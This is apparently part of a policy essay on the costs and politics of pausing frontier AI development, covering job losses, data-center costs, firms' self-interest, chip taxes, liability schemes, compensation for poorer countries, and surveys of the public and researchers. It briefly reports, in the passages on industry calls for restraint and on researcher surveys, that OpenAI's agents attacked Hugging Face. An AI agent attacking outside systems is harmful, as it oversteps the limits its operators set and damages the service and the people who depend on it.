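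Workers whose jobs AI threatens are the most obvious group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to show that, among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs AI can do most of fell by 13% relative to the jobs it can do least of. Other economists have found little sign of disruption in the labor market as a whole, and higher interest rates or earlier overhiring may explain some of the fall.

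Even if AI caused the whole fall, a pause might not help these workers much, because existing models would have caused it and companies could keep deploying them. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative plan for slowing down, a company moves many of its chips from research to serving customers. That would make current models cheaper to use and could speed up the replacement of workers whose jobs those models can already do. A pause would mainly help people whose jobs only a better model could do.

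Communities that oppose data centers might also gain. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American electricity grid, estimated that data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power for 2025–26, or about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves. A halt to training wouldn't lower those costs unless it also reduced construction. Less construction would hurt some places, such as Loudoun County in Virginia, which gets a large share of its tax revenue from data centers.

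### Self-interest in the debate

The companies that call for a slowdown might profit from one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race when he made them. A rule requiring every company to do the testing Anthropic already does would burden its rivals more. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

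Karpf doubts that evaluators inside a company could restrain it. Bank supervisors have power because a government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's fraud. The federal law that Amodei proposed in November would partly address this concern by making testing and embedded evaluators compulsory, but it doesn't address the complaint that he favors rules his own company can easily meet.

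Other critics see pacing as good business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson thinks the concern about safety is genuine, but that Anthropic's belief in its own mission has conveniently justified actions that serve its interests, such as collecting sensitive customer data.

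The charge is more plausible for some measures than for others. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay, and a law that imposed the same steps on its rivals might help it. But in the private investor's model, frontier AI companies lose more than two-thirds of their value when a two-year pause begins. A company that wanted only to protect its profits might ask for tests and a brief waiting period, but would be unlikely to ask for a long halt. Amodei's proposals stop short of a halt, which fits both Karpf's suspicion and Amodei's stated fear of losing to authoritarian states, so we can't infer his motive from them.

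Companies also have a less cynical reason to want rules that bind everyone. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones describes the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by pursuing its own interest but all end up worse off. He says each company reasons that it should stay in because the race will continue whatever it does and it may be safer than the others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives have said they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that Altman later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

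In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many such employees own shares in their companies, so a severe slowdown would cost them money. But the signers asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, which would cost them much less than slowing down now.

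Opponents of a slowdown have interests of their own. Leading the Future, a political group that fights state AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in 2026. On a smaller scale, safety researchers are among the people calling for more safety research, and a tax to fund it would pay their salaries. Yet one supporter of an early pause suspected that many of these researchers had been slow to ask for one because they love AI and look forward to the next model. An opponent of a pause, drawing a comparison with nuclear power, argued that a regulator whose only job was to prevent accidents would have little reason ever to lift one.

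Almost everyone who knows enough about the subject to testify has a stake in the answer. This is a good reason to check their numbers, but they can still be right.

### Making somebody pay

Jones has suggested to Gilson that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, could fund safety research. Chipmakers and AI companies would pay it first and pass part of it on to their customers. The tax might also slow AI development a little by making computing power more expensive.

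The tax could not easily raise the sums Jones has in mind. He thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk. Nvidia, which dominates the market, sold roughly $200 billion of data center products in the year to January 2026, so a 10% tax would raise about $20 billion. Raising $310 billion from the same sales would take a 155% tax, which would eliminate many of those sales. Even the $56 billion a year left after correcting Jones's rough estimate for ten years of spending would take a 28% tax. A chip tax also doesn't vary with risk, because a hospital running a harmless diagnostic model pays as much per chip as a company building superintelligence.

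A proposal called "apocalypse insurance" extends ordinary liability insurance, which makes people who endanger others pay for the damage they cause. Since nobody could collect after extinction, AI companies would have to pay everyone they endanger in advance, much as an airline might owe people a small sum for flying over their houses.

At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of extinction would entitle each American to $100,000. For 340 million people, that comes to $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. A company with $50 billion to spend could buy the right to impose a risk of at most 1 in 68,000. The scheme would effectively ban a company from building frontier AI unless it could show that the risk was tiny.

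Critics of the idea raised several objections:

- Nobody has an agreed probability from which to calculate the payment. One critic started from forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its output, and got about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. That value leaves out human life.
- Some people would refuse any sum. If a company needed everyone's consent, one of them could stop it.
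- A company might offer shares in the wealth that its superintelligence would create. It could promise humanity 91% of the future instead of 90%, which would be worth more than any cash payment, and carry on exactly as before.

The proposal came without a plan for carrying it out, and its proposer would settle for governments shutting AI development down. It is most useful as a statement of principle, that a company should not risk other people's lives without paying for it. But the same principle applies to benefits, so a fair charge would have to credit the company for the lives its models saved. If innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, a company that paid for all the risk without such a credit would stop even when the benefits were many times larger than the harms.

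The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a more practical version in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have become a disaster, a court would make the company pay extra damages for the disaster it had risked. The company would then pay for extreme risks before a disaster that could leave no one alive to compensate. This works only if near misses happen first and courts can tell how close they came to disaster.

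For payments between countries, the ozone fund is the obvious precedent, but the sums would be much larger. If AI would bring 4.5% growth, a one-year pause would leave incomes about 2.5% lower. Low- and lower-middle-income countries produce about $8 trillion a year, so full compensation would be about $200 billion a year, compared with roughly $4 billion from the ozone fund in more than three decades. Help in kind would be cheaper. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb, and a pause agreement could promise poorer countries free use of the best existing models and of any medicines discovered with them. That would make up for some of the delay, but it couldn't provide cures that depend on models not yet trained.

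### Surveys that name a price

The clearest American survey question about this trade-off is in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. They surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities at a slower rate", while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

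Later that May, Axios published a Harris poll in which 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. About nine in ten baby boomers agreed, compared with roughly three-quarters of the youngest adults. If Bostrom is right about people's interests, older people should be in more of a hurry. They may not expect AI to save them, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren.

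Polls that name no price give similar results:

| Survey | Price named | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Harris, 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | None | 72% wanted to slow AI down | 8% wanted to speed it up |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |

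The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules on AI. The AI Policy Institute polled about 1,000 voters, and the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults.

The size of the sacrifice may still matter to people. The questions differ too much to compare closely, and neither Gallup nor Harris described a sacrifice concrete enough for people to feel. "A slower rate" might mean the three to six days that Alexander's figures imply for cheap safety laws, or ten years. Gallup's other option also required people to favor weakening rules on safety and data security, which sounds bad regardless of how much it speeds up AI.

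Neither question covered what to do if China kept going. In the same Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% preferred rules to speed, at least 59% must have held both views. Their answers are consistent if they think the country can regulate AI without losing its lead. It probably can if it only requires safety reports, but probably not if it alone pauses development for a long time. The survey can't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

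People outside the West may answer differently. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online samples in poorer countries tend to include too many educated city dwellers, but the difference is large, so a pause designed to suit American opinion might be unpopular in the countries that would most need compensation.

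### What AI researchers prefer

Researchers are more divided than the public. The 2023 survey from which Jones took his probabilities of extinction covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them were asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not mean falling behind a rival. Even so, only about 35% chose a slower pace, while 27% chose the current one and 38% a faster one.

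In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70% of the 475 respondents, who were mostly academics, opposed halting research on human-level AI until someone found a way to control it fully. Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face and the recent acceleration that changed Amodei's mind, so researchers may be more cautious now. They also have an interest in continuing their work.

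### Why the answers are weak evidence

People say they will pay more than they actually do. Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared stated and actual payments across 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. The typical stated amount was about 1.35 times the real one, and a few studies with very large exaggerations raised the average to 2.6 times. Most of those studies concerned fairly ordinary purchases and donations, whereas nobody has practice in paying for a lower risk of extinction.

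Climate policy is a closer comparison. Support for it can look solid when the price is vague, then collapse when the price appears on a ballot. In a 2018 poll by the University of Chicago and the Associated Press, 57% of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. In Washington State, where concern about climate change is high, voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018.

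People are also bad at adjusting their answers to the size of the benefit. In a 1993 study, researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People might well give similar answers for a pause that removed 0.1 percentage points of risk and one that removed ten.

Behavior isn't a reliable test of what people want from AI either. An opponent of a pause doubted that the public dislikes AI, because chatbots have been among the most downloaded apps for years. But people can enjoy today's chatbots and still not want a superintelligence, just as they can drive a car and support a speed limit.

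A more useful survey question would state the price in terms people recognize. With growth of 4.5%, a one-year pause would eventually cost an average American about $1,400 a year. A survey could ask whether people would give that up, and wait a year longer for new treatments, to lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. It could vary the price, the reduction in risk and whether China had agreed to stop, and give each version to different people.
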